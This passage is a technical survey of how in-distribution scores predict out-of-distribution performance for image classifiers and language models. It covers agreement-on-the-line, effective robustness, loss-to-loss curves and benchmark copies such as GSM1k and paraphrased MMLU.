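The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true score of 60 is 6 points. The first row is for image classifiers built on CLIP, and the others are for fine-tuned language models.

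| Test data | Different last layer | Different order | Different tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial distortions | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only giving the copies different last layers reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too often on the OOD data. This put the agreement line too close to the diagonal, where ID and OOD values are equal, and made the estimates of OOD accuracy too high.

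Saxena and colleagues also combined fine-tuned versions of different pretrained language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, with different last layers. They fine-tuned the models on SQuAD and tested them on four other sets of questions, one about new Wikipedia articles and three about other kinds of text. ALine-D's average error ranged from 1.6% to 6.3%. A standard method that uses each model's confidence in its answers had errors from 4.0% to 24.4%, although it was slightly better than ALine-D on one of the four sets.

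These language models followed a common accuracy line despite being pretrained on different text. This surprised Saxena and colleagues, because image models with different pretraining often follow different lines. They suspect that the text collections were more alike than the image collections. The largest model had 7 billion weights, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models with more varied training could behave differently.

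### Why agreement and accuracy can share a line

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, returned to the Gaussian problem to explain the matching lines. They first considered shifts that only rescale the mean or the noise. Under these shifts, every linear classifier lies exactly on an accuracy line with slope m = α/γ. Whether agreement follows the same line depends on how similar the classifiers are. Baek et al. measured this similarity by ρ, the correlation between two classifiers' weighted sums, θ·x, among examples of the same class.

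Two classifiers that both have 50% accuracy agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, on both the ID and the OOD data. If ρ is 0, they agree on 50% of examples, which lies on the accuracy line. If ρ is 0.5, they agree on 66.7% of examples both ID and OOD, but an accuracy line with a slope of 0.7 would predict an OOD agreement of only 62%. Classifiers that are too similar therefore agree more on the OOD data than the accuracy line predicts, as the fine-tuned copies did.

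The theory treats a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier, with weight a, and its random starting point, with weight b, where a² + b² = 1. If the noise is equal in all directions, the similarity of two such classifiers is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ × (cosine between their starting points)

With many dimensions, two random starting points are almost perpendicular, so the last term is nearly zero. For a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.8, ρ is then about 0.48, compared with 0.96 if both classifiers had the same starting point. This could explain why copies with different last layers worked best, although Saxena and colleagues had no theory for their result.

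Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line matches the accuracy line in this setting when the best possible classifier is very accurate on ID data, the shift isn't too large, and the variance is spread over many directions. If a few directions contain most of the variance, the data behave as if they had only a few dimensions, and ρ varies a lot from pair to pair.

An earlier analysis, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), measured error by squared differences and found that the two lines share a slope but can have different intercepts. Estimates from the agreement line would then be off by the same amount for every model on that scale, so the ranking of the models wouldn't change.

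### When the check gives a warning

The main advantage of this method is that a poor fit in step 4 shows that the estimates may be unreliable before anyone uses them. ALine-D's average error was about 5 points on the wildlife photos and tumour images, where agreement had a low R². Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts where the R² for agreement was 0.95 or lower. On the 12 excluded shifts, ALine-D's errors ranged from 10% to 74% of the true accuracy, and the confidence-based method did better on 11 of them.

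Sometimes a weak linear fit for agreement wrongly suggests a weak fit for accuracy. When Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's output and tested them on pictures with random noise, the R² was 0.93 for accuracy but only 0.78 for agreement. Five other distortions produced a similar gap. In all six, a few directions contained an unusually large share of the variance, as expected from the theory.

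A missed warning is more serious, because the user would trust a wrong estimate. The 2025 theory provides some protection, because if one classifier falls far below the accuracy line, some pair's agreement should also be far from that line. When the slope is 0.8, the best classifier has 97.7% ID accuracy and the one below the line has 84.1%, then by the theorem, the resulting disturbance in agreement is at least 83% as large as the one in accuracy. But this bound covers only one of three components of the agreement error, and the other two could partly cancel that component.

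The check can miss a problem. The CLIP classifiers that differed only in the order or choice of training examples had a strong agreement line, but its slope was wrong. So besides checking for a high R², users need to know what made the models differ.

No check of this kind can detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. The models would give the same answers as before, so every pair would agree exactly as often on the new data as on the old. The agreement line would fit perfectly and lie on the diagonal, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy, however many answers had become wrong.

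The method also depends on fine-tuning. When Saxena and colleagues compared different pretrained models zero-shot, agreement did not reliably predict their OOD accuracy. So people who choose between chatbots without fine-tuning them still need labelled examples of their own task.

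## Fine-tuned language models and effective robustness

Fine-tuned language models are the closest counterpart to the image classifiers that first showed accuracy-on-the-line. Researchers can fine-tune every model on the same task data, so it is clear what "in-distribution" (ID) means. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2023, when fine-tuning on a single task was a standard way to use a language model. In most of these studies, ID scores predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) scores well if researchers had adapted all the models in the same way.

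### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset in which each answer is a span of text from an accompanying passage. They took new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, matched their lengths to those of the original passages, and paid crowd workers to write and answer questions under nearly the original instructions. The four sets therefore differ almost only in the source of their text, whereas question sets from different research groups also differ in who wrote the questions and how.

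They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard with their original weights and settings. The table shows how the models' F1 scores on each new set relate to their scores on the original test set.

| Source of the new passages | Slope | R² | Models' average drop in F1 | Humans' drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
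| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

A slope above 1 means one model's lead over another on SQuAD tends to grow on the new text. BERT-Large, a pretrained model, scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on the Amazon questions, while BiDAF, an older model, scored 77.2 and 56.2. BERT-Large's lead grew from 15.5 points on SQuAD to 24.6 points on Amazon. As with images, the probit scale improved the fit, raising the R² for Amazon from 0.89 to 0.94.

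The researchers produced the human scores themselves, answering about 1,000 questions per set after practising on 500. Their scores fell by at most 3 points, so the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon can't be due mainly to ambiguous or unanswerable questions. Miller and colleagues also found that differences between the sets in types of answer, sentence structure and reasoning accounted for only a small part of the models' drop.

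The line was less useful for choosing among the top models. XLNet, a pretrained model, ranked first on SQuAD with 95.1 but fifth on Amazon with 81.7. A variant, XLNet-123, scored 0.2 points lower on SQuAD but 4 points higher on Amazon. On the New York Times questions, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

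Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later looked for the same relation in other language tasks in *GLUE-X*. They kept the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks, and added 15 OOD test sets. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 12 million to 774 million weights, on each task.

The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the ID tests and 74.6 on the OOD tests. The drop varied greatly between tasks. The model's score fell from 97.3 to 94.7 for judging whether a review is positive, but from 74.3 to 37.9 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The OOD examples for the grammar task came from high-school English exams.

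Yang and colleagues describe the relation between ID and OOD scores as linear in most cases. The average scores they published for the 19 models support this, with an R² of 0.93. The main exceptions are two tasks in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The published scores give an R² of 0.36 for MRPC, which uses sentences from news stories, and 0.51 for QQP, which uses questions from the website Quora. Yang and colleagues call both correlations "extremely weak" in the appendix. In the main text, they describe the one for MRPC as inverse, but the published scores have a positive correlation of 0.60.

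The fit on QQP is weak partly because the models barely differ in-distribution. All 19 score between 88.6 and 90.6, while their OOD scores range from 65 to 77. On MRPC, the smallest T5 model ranks 15th in-distribution but second out-of-distribution. On both tasks, a model's ID score is a poor predictor of its OOD score.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many OOD tests for language models are too easy. For example, a model they fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDB film reviews. They therefore built BOSS, a suite of five tasks, each with one large ID dataset and three OOD datasets. They looked for OOD texts with different sources and content, and prioritized those on which a fine-tuned model lost the most accuracy.

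To get a wide range of ID scores, they varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of weights that training could change. They found four patterns:

- **A rising line.** This was the most common pattern. It appeared in all the tests of sentiment and of finding names in text, and in most tests of detecting toxic comments.
- **A rising line with a bend.** In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and much faster once the ID score was high.
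- **A V shape.** This appeared mainly when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose.
- **A falling line.** This appeared only for AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that a program had altered to fool a model.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bend and the V arise because models learn spurious features of the ID data, such as word overlap between two sentences, before they learn the task itself. This is plausible, but they did not directly test what the models had learned.

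The bend may also be partly due to plotting the scores as ordinary percentages. Suppose that, on the probit scale, every model's OOD score is its ID score minus 1.4. ID scores of 50%, 80% and 93% then correspond to OOD scores of about 8%, 29% and 53%. The first 30 points of ID improvement add 21 OOD points and the next 13 add 24, so a straight line on the probit scale looks bent when plotted in percentages.

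Rescaling the axes cannot straighten a V-shaped relationship between ID and OOD scores, but the V has limited practical importance. The example is ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models. The fine-tuned T5 model scored 89.4% on the ID test and 36.2% on ANLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The downward part of the V also comes from weaker or partly trained models. Among models past the turning point, those with higher ID scores still tend to do better OOD.

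BOSS shows that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can break down for fine-tuned language models, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues designed the suite to favour difficult shifts, and the datasets they chose to illustrate the bent, V-shaped and falling trends are all adversarial.

### Effective robustness

When the ordinary models follow a line, researchers can use the effective robustness of Taori and colleagues to check whether a particular model does better than its ID score predicts. For a model f, it is

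effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β is the baseline, the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from an ID accuracy x. On the logit scale,

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The function expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and w and b are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to a set of ordinary models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues obtained w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896 for ImageNet and its reproduction in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). The table applies this line to two invented models.

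| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 62.8% | 68% | 5.2 points |
| B | 85% | 75.2% | 75% | −0.2 points |

For model A, the logit of 0.75 is ln 3 = 1.099. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.524, and applying expit gives a predicted accuracy of 62.8%. The model's actual accuracy is 5.2 points higher.

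Model A has more effective robustness, but model B is still right more often on the OOD data. The line predicts a 12.4-point lead for B, so A would overtake it only if A's effective robustness exceeded B's by more than 12.4 points. Someone who wants the best OOD accuracy should therefore not choose a model by effective robustness. The measure is useful for testing whether a training method does anything beyond raising ID accuracy.

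### How the adaptation method changes the line

Awadalla and colleagues applied this measure to their 350-plus question-answering models, which had 11 million to 175 billion weights. They averaged each model's F1 over the 15 OOD datasets and fitted the baseline to models they had fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

Several choices made no clear difference to effective robustness:

- **Architecture.** BERT, GPT-2 and T5 process text in different ways, but models of all three types followed the same line after fine-tuning with an added layer that marks where the answer starts and ends.
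- **Size.** Larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.
- **Adapters and similar methods.** These train only a small share of the weights or a few added ones, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
- **Training for robustness.** Awadalla and colleagues tried two methods, RXF and FreeLB, that train models to withstand small disturbances.

Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on BOSS. Of the five robustness methods they tried, only FreeLB helped on more than half the datasets, and ordinary fine-tuning remained hard to beat.

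Awadalla and colleagues found that models used zero-shot or with in-context learning were well above the line. The best fully fine-tuned model led the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but their average scores on the other datasets were similar.

Among models fine-tuned on a few examples, those with the added answer-marking layer stayed close to the line. Those that learned to write the answer in response to a prompt were above it, perhaps because this format is closer to their pretraining task. For GPT models fine-tuned with prompts, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while the SQuAD score improved. The GPT models were larger than the others in this comparison, so their initial advantage could come from their size or architecture.

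Some of the 15 datasets differ from the average. On SearchQA, which uses questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, though the larger GPT-J and OPT-175B did. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models' scores rose much faster above a SQuAD score of about 70. This change in slope appeared on the logit scale, so linear axes can't be the cause.

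The scores in *GLUE-X* allow a similar check for GPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI. With one solved example per label in the prompt, it averaged 78.4 on the ID tests and 66.9 on the OOD tests. A straight line through the averages of the 19 fine-tuned models predicts an OOD score of 60.5 at that ID score, so GPT-3.5 is about 6 points above the line. ELECTRA-large still scores almost 8 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the OOD tests.

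On BOSS, GPT-3.5 compared much better with a fine-tuned model. The table shows some of the results when GPT-3.5 had ID examples in the prompt.

| Test set | ID or OOD | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | ID | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent (sentiment) | OOD | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| MNLI (whether a sentence follows) | ID | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| ANLI (whether a sentence follows) | OOD | 36.2 | 49.5 |
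| SQuAD | ID | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| SearchQA | OOD | 37.5 | 64.1 |
| NewsQA | OOD | 63.8 | 50.4 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-3.5 on every ID test in the table but lower on three of the four OOD tests. In those three cases, choosing by ID score would have selected the worse model. The comparison favours GPT-3.5, however, because Yuan and colleagues selected OOD datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. They also warn, as do Yang and colleagues, that GPT-3.5 may have been trained on some of the test data.

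These comparisons between particular models are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5. The more lasting lesson of the experiments is that a line fitted to fine-tuned models doesn't necessarily apply to prompted models.

### Why fine-tuning might lower effective robustness

Andreassen and colleagues studied how effective robustness changes between zero-shot use and full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after each epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end, it had disappeared on the ImageNet reproduction, but some remained on two other OOD sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

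The models' ID and OOD accuracies both rose during fine-tuning, even as their effective robustness declined. Models A and B in the example above could be the same model before and after further fine-tuning. Its OOD accuracy would rise by 7 points, from 68% to 75%, but it would need to rise by 12.4 points to keep the same effective robustness. Its effective robustness would therefore fall from 5.2 to −0.2.

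One possible explanation is specialization. SQuAD has its own patterns, such as short answers copied from the passage and questions that reuse some of the passage's words. A model that learns these patterns improves more on SQuAD than on other questions. A zero-shot model hasn't learned them from SQuAD's training examples, so its SQuAD score may understate how well it answers questions in general. With more fine-tuning examples, its SQuAD score moves closer to its general ability and the apparent advantage shrinks.

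Another possible explanation for the decline in effective robustness is that fine-tuning makes the model forget useful things from pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness. Forgetting how to do the pretraining task therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the decline, at least in this small model.

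Ordinary ImageNet models all failed on the same 4.8% of test images, but a pretrained model at its peak of effective robustness classified 10% of those images correctly. It was also unusually often right on images that more accurate models got wrong. This fits the theory of Mania and Sra, in which models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies stay near a line if the models mostly classify the same examples correctly. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained model's mistakes resembled those of ordinary models again.

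Unusual mistakes don't guarantee effective robustness, however. A fine-tuned version of CLIP had almost no effective robustness, even though its pattern of mistakes still differed from that of ordinary models.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness, including changing the order of easy and hard examples, but none worked at high accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on images and found similar OOD results for all except linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Linear probing averaged 61%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. In *GLUE-X*, linear probing of a language model gave low accuracy both ID and OOD.

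The evidence about changes during training comes from image models, so it can only suggest why language models behave as they do. The decline in GPT models between 16 and 1,024 examples is consistent with specialization, but Awadalla and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### When the ID test favours some models

Effective robustness depends on the ID test as well as the OOD test. This causes a problem when models were trained on different data. Suppose model C was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and model D to answer questions about news stories, and both are tested on Reddit posts.

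| Model | Wikipedia | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 75% |

D seems more robust than C when Wikipedia is the ID test, because it matches C on Reddit despite a lower ID score. Switching the ID test to news makes C seem more robust, even though neither the models nor their Reddit answers have changed.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test can change which image models appear more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using the ImageNet reproduction as the OOD test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when the ID test was held-out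 YFCC photos.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID tests, one for each training source:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests. The baseline is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above the plane. In the invented example, a plane that weights Wikipedia and news equally predicts the same Reddit score for C and D, so neither is more robust.

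Shi and colleagues compared models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, with ImageNet models. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic depictions of objects, using the plane raised the R² from 0.216 to 0.982. Across four OOD tests, it lowered the LAION models' average effective robustness from 6.0 points to zero.

Adding a second predictor can't make the fit worse on the models used to fit it, so these figures alone would be weak evidence. But the plane also predicted OOD accuracy better than the line did on models that Shi and colleagues had not used in the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average error fell from 22.6 to 2.6 points. On ImageNet-R, these models were still 7.5 points above the plane, compared with 39.8 points above the line.

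In question answering, too, part of the zero-shot models' effective robustness may come from treating SQuAD as their ID distribution. Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of them was well above the SQuAD line on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others were not. SQuAD was only part of these models' training data, so their position relative to the line is hard to interpret.

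The objection is only to the explanation of the scores, so a user can still compare models by their OOD scores without deciding whether the in-context model is "robust" or the fine-tuned one is specialized.

Shi and colleagues tested only image models and left language for future work. Their method requires knowing every model's training distribution, so it can't be applied directly to chatbots with secret training data. It also requires enough models to fit the plane, which becomes resource-intensive with more than two sources. Seegmiller and Preum's experiment with real user prompts compared matched pairs of models, so it doesn't settle whether instruction-tuned models follow a common line either.

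### Using the severity of mistakes

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) objected that the two-test method requires several evaluation runs, and proposed a different fix that needs only one ID test. They measured how severe a model's ID mistakes were instead of counting them. A model that mistakes an ostrich for a crane may have learned to look for long legs and a long neck, which also identify ostriches in drawings. One that mistakes it for a lion may have relied on the grass in the background, a spurious feature.

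They measured severity with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. If y is the right class and y′ is the model's answer, the LCA distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA of y and y′)

where f measures how specific a category is. Suppose that f is 10 for "ostrich", 6 for "bird" and 3 for "animal". Mistaking an ostrich for a crane then has a distance of 10 − 6 = 4, and mistaking it for a lion has a distance of 10 − 3 = 7. The model's score is the average distance over its mistakes, so lower is better.

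*LCA-on-the-Line* tested 75 models on ImageNet and five OOD datasets, 36 trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 trained with text. The two groups did not share a common line relating ID to OOD accuracy, because the models trained with text often did better OOD than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. But LCA distance on ImageNet had a strong linear relation with OOD accuracy across both groups.

The researchers also built a simulation in which one classifier used features that stay reliable after the shift and another used spurious ones. The classifier with spurious features had better ID accuracy, but the one with reliable features had a lower LCA distance and better OOD accuracy. This shows that LCA distance can distinguish the two classifiers when the hierarchy matches the reliable features. But a model could make severe mistakes for other reasons, so a high LCA distance doesn't prove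 that it relies on spurious features.

To apply the idea to language models, researchers would need a way to measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one. For tasks with many labels, they could use an existing hierarchy or build one by grouping similar classes, which also worked in the image experiments. Measuring closeness is harder for questions like those in SQuAD, where the answer can be any stretch of text, so there is no fixed set of classes to arrange.

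## Pretrained language models compared by loss and by benchmark

Most people use a language model as its developer released it, without fine-tuning it on their own task. These models have different and often secret training corpora, so in-distribution accuracy doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. Some researchers therefore compare models' losses on pairs of datasets. Others compare scores on a well-known benchmark with scores on a new or altered copy of it.

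### Loss instead of accuracy

Loss is defined for any text, so the same measure works for a pretraining corpus and for a set of exam questions. It can also improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to the right answer to a question and 25% to one of the wrong answers. After more training, these rise to 24% and 30%. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.61 to 1.43.

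This matters most for small models, which often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, therefore scored multiple-choice tasks by the loss on the correct answer alone, given the question. When they tried to predict error rates instead, their curves fitted several tasks badly, because weak models' error rates level off at chance.

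### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion weights, on six corpora that included web pages, mathematics and computer code. They then compared each model's loss on its own corpus with its loss on other datasets. Models trained on the same corpus fell close to a curve of this form:

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

- L_x is a model's loss on dataset x, here its own pretraining corpus, and L_y is the same model's loss on dataset y.
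- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on x and y that models trained on this corpus could reach with unlimited size and data.
- K sets how much excess loss on y goes with a given excess loss on x.
- κ sets how the curve bends. If κ is 1, it is a straight line.

The researchers estimated E_x and E_y by extrapolating from models of different sizes, then fitted K and κ. Taking logarithms gives log(L_y − E_y) = log K + κ log(L_x − E_x), a straight line with slope κ. This line plays the same role as the line for accuracies on the probit scale. K and κ are positive, so among models on one curve, a lower loss on x always predicts a lower loss on y.

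For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, E_x is 1.97. The fitted values for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, are K = 0.93, κ = 1.08 and E_y = 2.12. If a model's loss on FineWeb-Edu is 2.47, which is 0.50 above E_x, its predicted HellaSwag loss is 0.93 × 0.50^1.08 + 2.12 ≈ 2.56. The table also shows predictions for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and E_y = 0.07.

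| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted loss on HellaSwag | Predicted loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

The HellaSwag loss falls at nearly the same rate as the training loss. The ARC-Easy loss falls faster as the model improves, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the corpus, which models learn late. By contrast, each further reduction in loss on English web text brings a smaller reduction in loss on code.

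These curves also held for models with 3.3 billion weights and 20 times as much training compute as any model used to fit them. The fit was noisier for some tasks. In one test, the researchers used earlier runs on FineWeb-Edu and eight small models trained on a new corpus to predict how a large model would do after training on that corpus. The average error in the predicted loss was 1.6% for HellaSwag and 10.2% for ARC-Easy.

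The lowest loss a model can reach depends on its pretraining corpus. On HellaSwag, this loss is estimated at 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on code. Making the code models larger or training them on more code would not close this gap.

### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which training choices shift the curve, using over 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). They changed one choice at a time, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Where they couldn't train every combination, they added downloaded models and compared only those that matched in other major respects.

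They trained two architectures: Llama, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, a state-space model, which processes text very differently. The table gives the area between the old and new curves for losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
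| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Dividing by the width of the range gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte when the data changes and 0.01 when the architecture changes. Some downloaded models did lie off the curve of otherwise similar models with a different tokenizer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read and predict tokens, but they did not test that explanation.

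Individual models show the same pattern. The next table compares models with about 420 million weights after training on about 8 billion tokens. C4 is a corpus of general web pages, The Pile is a mixture of sources (here without its copyrighted parts), and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
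| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

Choosing between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models by their loss on FineWeb-Edu would give the better model for MMLU but the slightly worse one for HellaSwag. Choosing by loss on C4 would favor the C4 model instead, since the Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.17 there and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had 3.66. Lower loss on one dataset therefore reliably predicts lower loss on another only among models with the same pretraining data, and people choosing between released models rarely have a set of models that share it.

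### The same finding for images and text

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the image model CLIP. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on the ImageNet reproduction, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. The paper considered five possible causes of this smaller drop: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function.

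One experiment tested the effect of captions using 463,622 ImageNet photos whose original Flickr text had been recovered. Some models were trained on the photos with this text, and others on the same photos with ordinary class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP.

They also did the opposite experiment with the captioned photos in YFCC, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They pretrained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with labels assigned by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training. Its effective robustness was similar, even though it had no language model. The prompts and the loss function didn't explain CLIP's advantage either, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images, which left the distribution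 of the training images as the remaining explanation.

The image and language studies agree that data matters, which is encouraging because they used different models and measures. But neither establishes which property of the data matters. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, although they compared only a few image collections. Shi and colleagues showed for images that the choice of horizontal axis also affects which models seem to generalize well. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues redrew their plots with loss on C4 as that axis, changing the pretraining data still shifted the curve. Data therefore matters whichever axis is used, though the choice might affect which corpus seems better.

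### Limits of the loss studies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with up to 420 million weights on up to about 8.4 billion tokens. The models they downloaded had up to 20 billion weights, still far fewer than today's leading models. All of these models were trained only to predict text, so the results don't show whether the curves still hold after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

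The study also had no true pair of ID and OOD test sets. It compared many combinations of corpora and benchmarks, and only some of them used the model's own corpus as the reference distribution.

Finally, loss on the correct answer doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong answers, which also determine whether the model gets the question right. It still seems a reasonable substitute for accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models with the same loss on a task's correct answers had roughly the same error rate on it, whatever their pretraining corpus, though this may not hold when the loss is high. But models with equal loss can behave differently on particular kinds of input.

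### Three claims about benchmark copies

Users of finished models care about accuracy, so other researchers have tested such models on copies of popular benchmarks. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Rankings persist.** The models come in the same order on the copy.
- **Scores persist.** Each model scores about the same on the copy.
- **Scores fall predictably.** A model's old score determines how much it loses.

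Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on a benchmark. If they score 80%, 60% and 40% on a copy of it, the rankings stay the same and the scores fall predictably, by 10 points each. If they instead score 70%, 68% and 30%, the rankings still stay the same, but the scores don't fall predictably, because the models lose 20, 2 and 20 points.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, an influential early copy of the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, with 1,205 new problems. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the researchers matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. Annotators who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people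 solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

The leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets, while others lost up to 8%. The losses were systematic in some families, such as Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models. The drop therefore depended partly on who had built the model, whereas in the image reproductions nearly all models lost accuracy along one line. The models with the largest drops could still solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but answered more than half of GSM1k correctly, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many weights.

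### Rewording the questions

Rewording old questions is easier than writing new ones. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of almost every question they took from six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse than on the original wording, five did about the same and one did better.

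The rankings changed little. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the models' average scores ranged from 24%, about chance, to 87%, and models that different are easy to rank consistently. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 allows about 28 swapped pairs, which could be among the top models, whose scores are close.

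A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model memorised the questions. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that even models not deliberately exposed to HellaSwag lost about 21 points when its questions were paraphrased, because the new wording made the questions harder for all models. They therefore measured each model's drop relative to a clean model's.

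Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, the rank correlation between the original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions the correlation was 0.972, and the paper attributes the difference to the extra noise from using different questions. This is strong evidence that rankings persist across a broad range of models, though all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

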